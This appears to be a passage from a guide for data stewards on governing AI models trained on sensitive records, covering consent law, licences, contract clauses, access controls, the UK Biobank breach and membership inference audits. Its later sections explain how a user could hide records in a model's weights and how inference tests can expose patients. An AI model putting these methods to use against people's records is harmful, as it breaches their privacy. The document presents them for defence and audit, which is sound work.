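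If a steward trains only on the records of people who said yes, the model will learn less about people who are hardest to reach or have most reason to distrust the organisation. Foresight's researchers defended the use of national data partly because research often leaves out minorities and people with rare diseases. A steward can reduce this problem by spending more on reaching those people, but some will still refuse, which will make the model worse.

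Twenty-two people from one neighbourhood cannot represent the country, and DARE UK was mainly testing how to hold such a discussion. It plans a larger dialogue across all four UK nations. According to medConfidential, DARE UK also legally belongs to HDR UK, whose centre had approved Foresight. Conversations kept drifting to ChatGPT and similar tools. Many people who read "AI" on a consent form will probably think of a public chatbot, so the form should make clear whether the model will be one.

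### Old records whose subjects nobody can ask

A charity may have 30 years of case notes but hardly any current addresses for the people in them. In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has made such records easier to use for research. Its main data protection changes took effect in February 2026.

The Act defines scientific research as anything that can reasonably be described as scientific, whether or not it is commercial. A company testing a new way to predict strokes could qualify, while one adding case notes to improve a product it already sells would have a weaker claim. For health data, the research must still serve the public interest. The Act also confirms that people can consent to an area of research before its exact purposes are known, if the request meets recognised ethical standards and, where possible, lets them agree to only part of the research.

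Two other changes matter more for old records. Reuse for research now counts as compatible with the purpose for which an organisation first collected the data, if the required safeguards are in place. An organisation that collected records directly from people no longer has to tell each of them about a new research use if that would take disproportionate effort, but it still has to protect their interests, for instance by publishing the information.

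The compatibility rule does not cover data originally collected on the legal ground of consent, so an organisation will generally need new consent to reuse them. Oddly, this means a charity that asked volunteers for consent in 2012 may have to ask them again, while a hospital that never asked its patients may not have to. A steward should not take advantage of this difference. The Act also does not change the rules on confidentiality, so the hospital still needs a lawful way to disclose its notes.

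The steward should first check what people were told when the records were made. If a leaflet or intake form promised that only staff would read the notes, the steward should keep them out of training even where the law would allow their use. If nobody promised anything, the steward can publish its plans where former service users are likely to see them, allow several months for objections, and put the proposal to a panel that can refuse it.

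Publicising a project proves little by itself. The *AGD minutes* (June 2026) of NHS England's Advisory Group for Data record a discussion of what applicants should show when a project needs neither ethics approval nor permission to set confidentiality aside. The advisers wanted it to be clear what had changed because patients were involved. A steward could apply the same test to itself by publishing which records it removed or which uses it dropped after people objected.

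A data holder can also ask for consent from the people it can still find. Suppose a clinic has notes on 4,000 former patients and current addresses for 400. It writes to all 400. Of the 250 who reply, 90 refuse. Those who reply are not typical, but 36% is a high refusal rate, and there is no reason to assume that the 3,600 others would be more willing. The clinic should either train only on the records of the 160 who agreed, or use all the notes for ordinary statistics without training a model.

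## Writing terms for what trained models may do

The sickle cell charity's consent form makes promises, such as that the model will stay on the charity's own computers. The charity can keep these promises only if it can hold the company to the same terms. It could do so through a copyright licence, a database right, a contract or a community protocol. The choice matters most if the model reaches someone the charity has never dealt with.

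### Whom the terms bind

Copyright lets the owner of a text, photograph or recording stop others from copying it, and a licence permits copying on conditions. Anyone who copies the work without meeting those conditions infringes copyright, even if they have signed nothing, so the owner can enforce the conditions against strangers, which a contract wouldn't allow.

To license copyright, the steward must have a copyright to license. Nobody owns the copyright in a blood pressure reading or a diagnosis code. Hospitals generally own the copyright in notes their staff write, photographers usually own it in their portraits, and a helpline caller probably owns it in the words she typed. A helpline could therefore hold 50,000 chats and own the copyright only in what its paid counsellors wrote.

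A copyright licence also restricts a developer only if the developer needs the owner's permission. Creative Commons, the non-profit behind the best-known standard licences, explains that a licence does not regulate uses that don't need permission, for instance because of an exception to copyright. UK law lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for non-commercial computer analysis, and a contract can't take that right away. EU law also allows commercial mining unless the owner has reserved the right to refuse it. American courts decide case by case whether training is fair use. Australia's government rejected calls for a broad exception in October 2025, according to an update to The Conversation's *AI companies want copyright exemptions* (2025). The article argues that such exceptions leave creators with nothing to sell, and a broad exception would also leave a steward who relied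 on copyright with nothing to bargain with.

Even if a developer infringes copyright by copying works for training, the trained model may not itself be infringing. In November 2025 the English High Court held in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that an image generator was not an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it, because its weights did not store them. The ruling was open to appeal, but a steward would be unwise to rely on copyright against someone who has only the weights.

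In the UK and the EU, anyone who invests substantially in gathering or checking the contents of a database can stop others from extracting a large part of it, usually for 15 years. This database right can cover collections of facts, which copyright often doesn't protect. The investment must go into collecting material that already exists. A hospital that writes notes while treating patients may have no right in them, whereas a charity that spent years gathering notes from 40 clinics probably has one. The United States and New Zealand have no equivalent.

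A contract doesn't depend on any property right, so the company can promise not to do things that the law would otherwise mostly allow. But the charity would face the same limit as the helpline's trustees, because the contract wouldn't bind an insurer that bought the weights from one of the company's employees.

A community protocol sets out how a community expects people to treat its material. Members follow it out of custom and respect, while outsiders have to follow it only if they sign a contract that includes it. *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* (Kukutai, 2024) describes digital labels that communities attach to material in public collections, such as the Passamaquoddy tribe's 1890 wax cylinder recordings in the Library of Congress. The labels have no legal force, but they state the community's conditions, which helps researchers who want to follow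 them. They would not help much after training, because someone who downloads a model's weights never sees the labels on the recordings it was trained on.

### Te Hiku Media's guardianship licence

The Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media combines a contract with a protocol. It has broadcast from Kaitaia, in New Zealand's far north, since 1990 and belongs collectively to five tribes. Te Hiku Media's *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (2022) describes how it built an archive by interviewing native-speaking elders and recording community meetings. The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* (2025) puts the archive at around 1,000 hours of Māori speakers, while *How AI is helping revitalise indigenous languages*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, gives 3,500 hours of native speech.

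Transcribing all this by hand was too slow, so in 2018 Te Hiku won public funding to teach computers Māori. It asked people to record themselves through an app. Within ten days, about 2,500 people had made some 200,000 recordings, totalling 310 hours, according to MIT Technology Review's *A new vision of artificial intelligence for the people* (2022). Te Hiku told them it would look after the audio as a guardian and the speakers would still own it. Its software now transcribes Māori with 92% accuracy and speech that mixes Māori and English with 82%, according to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*.

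Te Hiku Media calls its terms the Kaitiakitanga licence, after the Māori word for guardianship, and has written a version for each of its main tools. The *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* applies to an online service that other people's software can use to transcribe speech. The licence covers the data, the models derived from it and the tools built from both. Users may have access as long as their intentions align with Māori customs and values. As Kukutai reports, the licence bans surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data, building collections of Māori text or speech, and anything that conflicts with the principles of Māori data sovereignty. Users must sign a legally binding agreement not to do these things before they get access.

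The signed agreement makes the licence a contract, and the online service adds practical protection because users can send in audio and get back text without receiving the weights. But a customer could run thousands of hours of radio through a transcription tool and use the transcripts to train a rival model. Te Hiku Media's *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License*, for its transcription website, therefore treats any attempt to use the site to build Māori datasets or language models as a direct violation.

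People who upload recordings to Kaituhi remain the guardians of those recordings and decide whether Te Hiku may use them to improve its services. The terms for Rongo, its pronunciation app, make Te Hiku the guardian of what users share and let it train its own models on the recordings. Someone who uses both tools would have to read both licences to know that the terms differ.

A steward who copies the idea should tighten the wording. In a court dispute, a judge would have to decide what it means for a company's intentions to align with Māori values. A list of specific banned uses would help with this. Te Hiku also describes its text as a living licence that will change over time, so a company could argue that it agreed only to the version it signed. Dated versions would help with that problem.

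Some critics doubt that New Zealand law can protect the database at all. The business site B2B News cites a 2024 Newsroom report that raises this doubt, and quotes the intellectual property expert Lynell Tuffery Huria, who thinks copyright law ignores the Māori perspective. Kukutai says that New Zealand has no Māori data sovereignty law and that its Privacy Act does not recognise collective privacy. Before the 2026 election, the Labour party promised protections for artists and creators (Tukaki 2026, *AI ON OUR TERMS*), but nobody can sue over an election promise.

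The critics are probably right about people who have signed nothing. Someone who obtained the recordings without signing might be liable only for infringing copyright in them, and nobody owns copyright in the language itself. Te Hiku's best protection is its control of the recordings, which lets it refuse access. It has turned down several companies that wanted to commercialise its data, according to the journalist Rina Chandran. But these refusals did not stop ChatGPT from learning to write fluent Māori from material that OpenAI took without permission.

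### A voice that belongs to three tribes

A newer project at the University of Waikato shows how hard it can be to decide who should set the terms. The computer scientist Te Taka Keegan and his student Kingsley Eng built a synthetic voice that speaks the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect. *maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026), an IEEE Spectrum article republished by Telkom University, describes how they recorded Ngaringi Katipa, a translator and teacher. The recordings yielded 7 hours and 45 minutes of usable speech, where developers usually want hundreds of hours. Keegan and Eng first converted text into symbols for its sounds, so the model did not have to learn pronunciation rules from scratch.

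The synthetic version of Katipa's voice had a word error rate of 6.78%. Sixty-eight fluent speakers could tell human clips from synthetic ones 65% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Some of Katipa's own family got it wrong. A stranger with a copy of the model could make her appear to say almost anything.

Keegan has explained the legal position in two ways. In the IEEE Spectrum account, the voice belongs to Katipa under ordinary intellectual property law. In 1News' *'What is real?'* (2025), he said that from a legal, non-Māori perspective the speaker gives up her right to it. A steward should settle in writing who legally owns the voice before the first recording. Keegan thinks the more important Māori question is who should be the voice's guardian, since it also carries the speech of the speaker's community.

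Te Ao Māori News' *University of Waikato AI voice project backs Māori-led ‘sovereign AI’* (2026) reported in February that the voice was close to public release. By May, Keegan was keeping the model private and talking to the three tribes Katipa belongs to, Waikato, Maniapoto and Raukawa, about making them its guardians. The team was free to offer them that role because Google had funded the work without attaching conditions or claiming a stake. The New Zealand company Catalyst IT has donated a year of hosting and computing power.

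The tribes will need to agree on how to make decisions together, for example whether one can veto a use the other two want. They will also need control of the files, because the software behind the voice can run offline on an ordinary computer, and anyone who copies the model can use it without the guardians knowing.

### Three licences for disabled people's photographs

Many organisations have no servers or lawyers, so Choksi and colleagues tried a simpler approach with the three disability organisations in their study. They helped each one write a licence to publish with its 400 photographs.

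The researchers first interviewed each of the three project leads for about 90 minutes about how their organisation made decisions. The lead of a Kenyan organisation for people with visual impairments described a contractor who had contacted children's families directly, which confused the parents. The leads then attended a 90-minute webinar, where they imagined their photographs as a library and set rules for borrowing and penalties for misuse. Finally, each lead spent an hour with a researcher building a licence from five modules: attribution, allowed uses, restrictions, share-alike and community values. Share-alike means that anyone who adapts the material must release the result on the same terms.

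Each lead could start from CC0, a Creative Commons licence that gives up control completely, or from CC BY-SA, which requires credit and share-alike. All three chose CC BY-SA and added their own conditions.

| Organisation | What it allowed | What it ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Kenyan organisation for people with visual impairments | Research, AI training, accessibility work and socially useful products, with credit | Changing the photographs, pornography, defamation, surveillance and claims of exclusive ownership |
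| Second organisation | Media, research, education and AI development, and perhaps commercial use | Facial recognition, military and police use, stigmatising content, profiling and re-identifying people |
| Organisation of people with dwarfism | Uses that represent disabled people fairly | Use by the media or for-profit companies, and any pharmaceutical or entertainment use |

The last organisation's bans come from its history. It has long refused requests to use its material to market treatments for dwarfism, and the uses its licence forbids include wrestling, circus performance and demeaning costumed characters. Its members do not want developers to present them as people who need to be changed.

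Some of the choices conflict with the project's aim. A ban on for-profit companies excludes most of the firms that make image generators, and those generators' poor pictures of people with dwarfism were a reason for collecting the photographs. The Kenyan organisation allowed AI training but not modification, although developers routinely crop and resize photographs before training on them. An hour with a worksheet was not enough to catch this problem, which a lawyer would probably have noticed.

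The conditions are also hard to combine with CC BY-SA, which allows anyone to reuse and adapt a work, even for profit. Creative Commons says its licences do not require users to follow a licensor's special requests. If a website displays "CC BY-SA" beside the photographs, a developer could treat the ban on surveillance as a request. Each organisation would do better to publish its terms as a separate licence with its own name. Share-alike may not help either, because it is unsettled whether a model counts as an adaptation of the photographs it was trained on.

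The Kenyan project lead asked whether the terms were "just suggestions in the hope" that people would respect them, and whether Hugging Face, a website where developers share datasets and models, would monitor compliance. The lead from the dwarfism organisation also asked who would do the monitoring, but took some comfort from the idea that people who use Hugging Face are familiar with licences. This seems optimistic, because people who make sexualised pictures of disabled people are unlikely to read the licence. The leads also didn't know how the terms would work in other countries.

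Choksi and colleagues accept that a licence can't guarantee proper use without technical controls and money for enforcement. They did not study the licences in use, so we don't know whether any developer has obeyed them. An organisation in this position could at least make developers identify themselves and accept the terms before downloading, as Hugging Face allows. It would then have a list of people who had agreed, and something closer to a contract with each.

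### Clauses for a training agreement

The sickle cell charity is in a stronger position because it knows which company wants the records and can refuse. It should use a contract, and the clauses below are a starting point for its lawyer. For each one, suppose that an insurer later gets hold of the model.

> Purpose: The company may use the records only to train and test a model that predicts severe pain attacks in people with sickle cell disease, so that their doctors can treat them sooner. It may not use the records or the model for anything else.

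Permitting one purpose is safer than banning a long list of them, because the list will always miss something. The charity should still name the uses it fears most, such as doubting patients who ask for pain relief, so that the company can't say it misunderstood. The insurer hasn't agreed to limit its use to any purpose, so it could use the model to set prices unless data protection or discrimination law stopped it.

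> The model's weights, including add-ons and unfinished versions, stay on the charity's computers. The company sends a patient's details to the model and receives a prediction. The company may not copy the weights or use the predictions to train another model.

This clause mentions add-ons because a developer can put most of what it learned from the records into a small LoRA adapter and claim that it never copied the model. If the company follows the clause, the insurer can get the weights only by breaking into the charity's systems, which is a crime. If the company insists on its own copy, a leak becomes much more likely, and the charity would have to ask the patients for consent again.

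> These terms also cover any model the company makes with the help of this one, whether by training it further, merging it with another model, or training a new one on its predictions or on artificial records it generates. The patient committee must approve each of these models before work on it starts. Anyone else must sign these terms with the charity before receiving one.

The last sentence lets the charity sue a second company directly. Without it, each company would have a contract only with the company before it, and the charity might lose its claim if one of them closed. An insurer that signed would be bound by every term. If an insurer got the model without signing, the charity could still sue the company that released the model.

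> Every six months the company reports to the charity on each version of the model, including who has used it and why. It tells the charity within two days if it suspects that anyone else has a copy, or if it expects to be sold or to close.

The insurer might get the model legally by buying the company. If it buys the whole company, the company must still keep its promises. If it buys only the software from a bankrupt company's liquidator, those promises may not bind the insurer, so the agreement should also state that the company has no right to sell the weights. Two days' warning gives the charity a chance to object before a sale.

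> The charity may appoint an expert to test the model and inspect the records of its use once a year, and at any time if the charity suspects a breach. The company pays for these audits.

The charity should settle this before training, while the company still needs its agreement. The charity will have no right to inspect the insurer's computers without a court order. But if it keeps a copy of every version of the model, an expert can compare those copies with whatever the insurer is using, which could give a court a reason to act.

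> When the agreement ends, the company deletes any records, weights and later models it still holds, including backups, and a director signs a statement that it has done so. If a patient withdraws, the company leaves her record out of all later training.

Nobody can prove that no copy remains, but a director who has to sign a statement that the company has deleted its copies is more likely to check. The company's deletion does not remove the insurer's copy, so the charity would have to ask the insurer to delete it and go to court if it refused.

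> If the company breaks these terms, the charity may cut off its access at once. The company pays £100,000 for each unauthorised copy or model, hands over anything it earned from that copy or model, and pays the cost of pursuing anyone else who has it. These promises continue after the agreement ends.

The fixed sum means the charity doesn't have to prove its loss from a leak, which would be hard when the harm falls on patients. English courts will enforce such a sum if it isn't out of proportion to the interest it protects. In 2015 the Supreme Court upheld an £85 parking charge on that basis. The charity also needs money to bring a case, so the company could leave a deposit with a solicitor at the start. The insurer would owe none of this money, although a court might order it to stop using a model it knew was confidential.

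UK Biobank's experience shows that a signed agreement doesn't prevent a breach. The company will probably want to change some of these terms, and the charity can give way on the size of the payment, the timing of reports and even who pays for audits. It should not give way on where the model's weights are kept. It can enforce that term by controlling its own computers, whereas with most of the others it has to discover a breach and then persuade a court to act.

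## Controlling access to the records

The sickle cell charity can keep the model's weights on its own computers only if it also controls how the company accesses the records. It could send the company a copy of the records, let the company's staff work inside a secure data environment, or use federated training, in which the company sends its training software to wherever the records are.

### Copies, secure environments and federated training

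Sending the developer a copy costs the least to set up, because the charity needs only a contract and an encrypted transfer. After that, the charity knows only what the developer tells it about how the copy is used. This suits material that people want strangers to use, such as the photographs the disability organisations published, but it is a bad way to share case notes.

Users of a secure data environment log in from their own offices. The system logs what they do, and the steward can close an account within minutes. When a user wants to take something out, such as a table for an article, a checker should look at it first. Few charities could afford to build such a system. UK Biobank (2026) puts the initial funding for its platform, which tens of thousands of researchers have used, at £20 million. A small steward can instead pay a university or health service to keep its records in an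 existing environment. The agreement with the host should give the steward the final say on who can use the records and what they can take out. Otherwise, the host's staff will decide both.

In federated training, the developer sends the charity a program and a starting set of weights. The charity's computer trains the model on its records for a while and sends back only the changed weights, so the developer never sees the records. If several organisations take part, the developer averages their weights in proportion to how many records each holds, then sends out the result for another round, and this repeats many times. For example, if one weight comes back as 0.20 from a charity with 300 records and 0.40 from a hospital with 700, the new value is 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.7 × 0.40 = 0.34.

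The developer also has the weights, which the charity wanted to keep. In federated training, the weights sent back in each round can reveal even more than the finished model because they show what a small set of records changed. Researchers have reconstructed training images from updates like these. A malicious program could also copy records into the weights, so someone at the charity has to read the code before running it. In 2022, DARE UK funded nine short projects on linking secure environments. It found great promise in federation, but analysis across fields remained difficult.

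| | Sending a copy | Secure data environment | Federated training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can the steward see? | What the developer reports | Logins, activity and files going out, if someone reads the logs | The training code and the weights it sends back |
| What can it stop? | Nothing, without going to court | All work, at once | Further rounds of training |
| What can it undo? | Nothing it can verify | Anything still inside | Nothing, once the weights have left |
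| What does it cost a small organisation? | A lawyer's time, and much more if something goes wrong | The host's fees and someone to check outputs | A suitable computer and a technician who can read the code |

For most small stewards, the best choice is probably to keep their records in another organisation's secure environment. Federated training makes more sense for a group of clinics that are not allowed to pool their records. The clinics could do the averaging and keep the finished model inside a secure environment, so that the developer never receives the weights.

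### The UK Biobank breach

From 2012, UK Biobank let approved researchers download its data after their institutions signed a contract to keep the data secure, share them with nobody and delete them when the project ended. In 2024 it began requiring nearly all researchers to work on its secure platform, and blocked downloads of the original files.

On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher emailed to say that someone was selling the volunteers' records on Xianyu, a consumer marketplace owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. Staff found more than 160 listings of possible interest. Most offered help with analysis, or statistics that were already public, but three appeared to offer records of individual people, and one of those covered all 500,000 volunteers. Staff approached that seller as a possible buyer and received screenshots, which they traced to a research project.

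The records had no names or addresses. In *UK* (2026), an article for the broadcaster Deutsche Welle, Hallam reports that a minister told Parliament they might include month and year of birth, lifestyle habits and mental health, and that nobody could be completely sure they would not identify anyone. In *The latest Biobank Screwup (April 2026)* (2026), medConfidential objected, as it had to Foresight's data, that knowing a little about someone is enough to find the rest of their record.

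The investigation by UK Biobank's board, published in June, found that the data had been taken off the platform against the rules. Early coverage had suggested that the institutions obtained it in the normal way. Civil Society's *Research charity refers itself to ICO* (2026) described data "downloaded by three Chinese academic institutions". Researchers could still download their own results, and nobody checked whether those files contained people's records. UK Biobank believes that the people responsible altered the records and then exported them. Two of them, a postgraduate at one hospital and a temporary employee at another, were not registered users and had used the accounts of researchers who were. The source of the third dataset remains unclear.

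The contract forbade all of this, but it bound the institutions, not the postgraduate, who had borrowed a login. UK Biobank already knew the platform needed a check on outputs. In 2025 it had agreed with NHS England and the government to keep family doctors' records off the platform until there was one, but the diagnoses already on it had no such protection.

UK Biobank notified the ICO on 17 April and the government on 20 April. Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data. On 23 April UK Biobank closed the platform to everyone. Digital Health's *Health data from UK Biobank listed for sale on Chinese website* (2026) reported plans to strictly limit the size of files leaving the platform and to monitor exports daily. UK Biobank expected to reopen in early May, but its board then decided to keep the platform closed until it had a proper check on outputs.

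The closure lasted much longer. *UKB-RAP* (Collins, 2026) set out a plan to let researchers back in stages from September, at first without any downloads. Limited manual checks would follow later in the year, and automated checks by early 2027. Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reports that by 22 October an outside security firm had cleared the platform, but UK Biobank was still waiting for approval from the government and the bodies that supply health data. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) advertises a 16 December briefing on the staged reopening. The missing check has delayed honest researchers' theses and projects.

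Closing the platform shut 28,582 researchers out of UK Biobank's data in a morning, but it did not affect copies that researchers already held. In April, about 1,200 projects still had data they had downloaded before the rules changed, and their contracts let them keep it until they finished. About 700 institutions had failed to confirm that they had deleted data from projects whose contracts had expired. UK Biobank is still writing to institutions about files it sent them years ago.

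medConfidential's *Biobank’s assurances get broken yet again* calls the investigation "neither comprehensive nor forensic". The committee interviewed seven executives and two volunteers, all on one day, and no other staff. It discussed earlier cases of researchers posting data online by accident but did not investigate them. The criticism is fair, and the committee itself acknowledged that it relied heavily on the institutions' accounts and had little chance to verify them. Its main finding, that the platform had no check on outputs, is still credible because it embarrasses UK Biobank.

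The ICO told Civil Society that it was "making enquiries". Its criminal investigators also asked UK Biobank for information to establish whether someone outside the charity had committed an offence. The Information Commission took over the ICO's work in September (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026). Neither regulator appears to have published any findings on the breach.

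### What a small charity can learn from it

UK Biobank's volunteers are not a marginalised group. They agreed to take part, they have an advisory group, and on average they are healthier and better off than the British population. Nine days after the tip-off, a minister was answering questions about them in Parliament. UK Biobank could write to about 425,000 of them, and by 22 May, 158 had confirmed they were withdrawing. A helpline could not write to most of its callers, so it might learn that it had lost their trust only when fewer people rang.

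UK Biobank does not give researchers unedited free text from health records, because the text could identify someone. A helpline's transcripts are almost entirely free text, so a similar leak could do much more harm.

Controlling access is in some ways easier for a small charity. UK Biobank estimated that checking every file by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, or roughly one for every 350 researchers. At that rate, a charity with ten researchers would need about six days of a checker's time a year. Trained models take longer to check than tables, but the charity could still check everything. Its staff can also know all ten researchers by name, and phone one whose account is busy at an unusual hour.

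A data trust, cooperative or charity can copy UK Biobank's method of tracing leaks at little cost. Each project receives the same records under different participant codes, so the codes in a leaked screenshot show which project it came from. This doesn't prevent leaks, but it gives users who know about it a reason to protect their passwords.

### Checking tables and other results

Checkers look for counts small enough to identify a particular person. UK Biobank tells researchers to round small counts or leave them out, and to exclude any omitted counts from totals. Suppose a hostel reports that 37 of its 40 residents do not have HIV, but leaves out the number who do. Anyone can work out that three residents have HIV, and a member of staff may be able to guess who they are.

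Software can do much of this checking. DARE UK funded SACRO (Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs) to build tools that flag risky results so that a human checker can concentrate on them. UK Biobank plans to go further with an AI system that inspects files and refers only some of them to people. That may be necessary with tens of thousands of users, but a small steward has less reason to risk software missing something.

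### Why a trained model can be a leak

A person can read through a table of 20 numbers but not a model with 10 million weights. DARE UK said that specialists understand the risks of ordinary statistics well, but that it was largely unknown how far an attacker could use a trained model to identify people. It also asked SACRO to work on this problem. The board's investigators at UK Biobank saw "a reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt a model trained on volunteers' data to reproduce that data.

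A support vector machine, a common tool for sorting cases into two groups, keeps some of its training records in the finished model by design. Other models memorise records by accident, and tests can find some of these.

A dishonest user could also hide records in a model. Developers usually store each weight as a four-byte number, and changing the last byte hardly affects the model's predictions. A model with 10 million weights therefore has room for 10 megabytes of hidden data, enough for 160 yes-or-no facts about each of 500,000 people. The file would look like a normal 40-megabyte model, so a size limit that blocked it would also block honest models of that size. A steward can destroy anything hidden in the last byte by rounding off the weights before release, but the model will still contain whatever it has memorised.

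Stewards deal with this risk in very different ways. UK Biobank's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models* lets researchers share a trained model with outsiders unless they conclude that it could reproduce volunteers' records or generate equivalent ones. Researchers who want to publish a model or sell access to it therefore decide for themselves whether that is safe.

HIC Services' *Guidance on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models in our TRE* describes a better arrangement. Staff at this Scottish secure environment use testing tools to attack a model before deciding whether to release it, and they warn researchers that they may refuse. UK LLC, which holds data from long-running British health studies, does not let any model out. In December 2025 researchers could still ask to bring in partly trained models, but since May 2026 UK LLC has not allowed this,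 which rules out the cheap method of adapting an open model such as gpt-oss.

A steward that keeps a model in a research environment also has to work out how people will use it, because these environments rarely suit a live service that doctors consult during appointments. The sickle cell charity would probably need a separate server that holds the model but none of the records. The charity should check the model as carefully before moving it there as it would before giving it to the company.

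### The American rule on genomic models

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) controls access to large collections of genetic data. NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) treats a generative model trained on these data, including its weights, as a "data derivative". Researchers may train such a model if NIH has approved the use, but may share it only with collaborators whom NIH has also approved. They must give up the model when the project closes, though they can ask to renew the project to keep using it. They may not put the data into public AI tools.

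NIH meant this rule to be temporary. In May 2025 it published a *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools*, asking for ways to limit leaks without holding back research.

A charity's contract should define any model trained on the records as part of the records, so that every restriction on copying, sharing and deletion also covers the model. The definition should include all models, not just generative ones, because a model that only predicts a risk score can also leak the records.

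NIH still relies heavily on researchers' promises. Researchers can hold the data on their own institutions' systems, but they must attest that those systems meet a strict security standard, according to COGR, an association of American research institutions. NIH can punish a researcher who keeps a model after the project closes, but only if it finds out. UK Biobank's contract also required deletion, and hundreds of institutions never confirmed that they had complied.

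### Signs that access control is failing

A steward should look into any of these before it approves another user:

- Users say the controls don't work. medConfidential (2025) quoted a letter from UK Biobank researchers warning that "a nefarious user could trivially export data" from the platform. That was a year before the breach.
- Records keep turning up in public. Researchers had accidentally posted UK Biobank data alongside their computer code dozens of times, according to Digital Health, or more than 500 times by medConfidential's count. UK Biobank's *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories* calls such cases rare and says that it finds them within 24 hours.
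- Exceptions pile up. About 200 institutions had exemptions from UK Biobank's ban on downloads.
- An account is active while its owner is on holiday, or from two cities in the same hour.
- A file of "results" has about as many rows as the collection has people.
- The checker has approved every request for a year. The users may all be careful, but it is more likely that nobody is reading the files.
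- Confirmations of deletion arrive late or not at all. The steward should refuse new access until it has them, as UK Biobank now plans to.
- An outsider finds the leak first. UK Biobank paid a company to watch the internet and the dark web for its data, and still learned about the listings from a stranger's email. A small charity should publish an address for such reports and make sure that someone reads them every day.

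## Auditing the models trained on the records

The sickle cell charity's agreement lets it send an expert to test the company's model once a year. The charity first has to decide what it wants to find out, because "audit" can mean three separate checks, and a model can pass one and fail another.

| Question | Test | Access the expert needs |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer train the model on these records? | Match the developer's list of training files against the steward's, or run a membership inference test | Training logs for the match; weights, or a service that reports probabilities, for the test |
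| Can someone get the records back out? | Give the model part of a record and see whether it supplies the rest | Queries for a rough answer, weights for a thorough one |
| Does the model harm or underserve the people in the records? | Compare its errors across groups, on cases it has not seen | Queries, plus what really happened in each case |

Anyone who can send the model an input and read its answer has query access. With the weights, an expert can also calculate the probability the model assigns to any text. Training logs are the developer's notes of which files it used, in what order, and which versions of the model it saved during training.

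### Did the developer train on these records?

The company says it trained on the charity's records, but the charity still needs to know whether the company excluded the records of patients who withdrew and whether it used the records in its other products. After a leak, the charity would also want to know whether another developer's model was trained on them.

Checking the developer's training logs is the quickest way to find out whether a model was trained on particular records. A program turns each file into a short code, called a hash. Identical files always produce identical hashes, so the data holder and the developer can compare lists without showing each other any records. Changing even one comma changes the hash, so the auditor also needs to know how the developer reformatted the files. The comparison won't reveal files that a dishonest developer leaves off its list.

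Without logs, the expert can try membership inference, which works because models tend to assign slightly higher probabilities to their training text than to similar text they weren't trained on. The expert scores a record by averaging the probability the model assigns to each token (a word or part of a word). A standard letter scores high on any model, so the stronger tests subtract the record's score on a reference model trained on similar data without that record.

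Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured how much this can reveal. They used OLMo 2, a language model with 1 billion weights whose developer has published its data and training recipe. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents, mostly scientific papers, Wikipedia pages and forum posts, and chose one document from each pair at random to add to the training data. Then they re-ran a late stage of the training and used the developer's original model, trained without the added documents, as the reference.

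Including an unfamiliar document once in the training data made each of its tokens about 2% more probable on average, but the variation between documents was larger than that. When the test was set to wrongly flag only 1% of the documents left out of training, it caught 3.8% of those included. A version that adjusted for the noise in each document's score caught 8.8%. Both versions used a reference model, and a real auditor would have a worse one. No method without a reference model caught more than 1.6%.

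In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models to find out how well membership inference could work. They measured how often the test scored a random training record above a random outside one. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Under normal training conditions the test stayed below 70%, and it reached 55% on their largest model, which had about 1 billion weights. For one smaller model the result rose from 62% to 74% when they halved the training data and went through it twice.

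Repetition matters for a small steward because a developer who adapts an existing model to a few thousand case notes will often train it on them several times. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, the test detected 6% of scientific papers that had appeared once, 41% of those that had appeared four times and 79% of those that had appeared eight times, though these figures are rough because each level had only about 100 pairs. A fine-tuned model is therefore probably easier to test than a general one trained on the same notes once among billions of pages. Both experiments used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and Hayes and colleagues found no steady relation between size and vulnerability, so the results can't be extrapolated to larger models with confidence. Many commercial services also don't report probabilities, so an auditor may have to rely on the model's answers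 alone, and *Pop Quiz Attack* (2026) notes that such tests have had uneven success.

### What a positive result is worth

Suppose a steward with 10,000 records fears that 100 of them have ended up in someone's model, but does not know which. Its test catches 10% of the records that the developer used and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will flag 10 of the 100 and 99 of the other 9,900. Only 10 of the 109 flagged records, or 9%, were in the training data. In symbols:

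(0.10 × 0.01) / (0.10 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 0.09

A positive result is much stronger evidence if the tester already has good reason for suspicion. For example, an addiction clinic might train a model on its patients' full medical histories. An insurer might have a copy of one applicant's history and think there is a 50% chance that she attended the clinic. If the same test flags her, the insurer can be 91% sure she did. The test would miss nine in ten of the clinic's patients, but with thousands of applicants the insurer would identify some. *SoK* (2024), which covers such attacks on fine-tuned models, makes the same point about sensitive data. A test that gives a steward poor evidence can therefore still expose some patients.

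A steward usually cares about a whole collection, where the evidence is much better because small effects add up. Banaei and colleagues calculated that 13 of their matched pairs would be enough to detect training on a set of documents four times out of five. With a weaker reference, a public version of the model from before the last stage of training, they would have needed 87.

The pairs are essential. Scientific papers that the researchers had kept out of the training data also became about 4% more probable per token, apparently because the model had seen similar papers. This increase was larger than the effect of including a paper. A helpline that compared its transcripts with ordinary web pages could therefore wrongly conclude that a developer had used them when the developer had used another helpline's.

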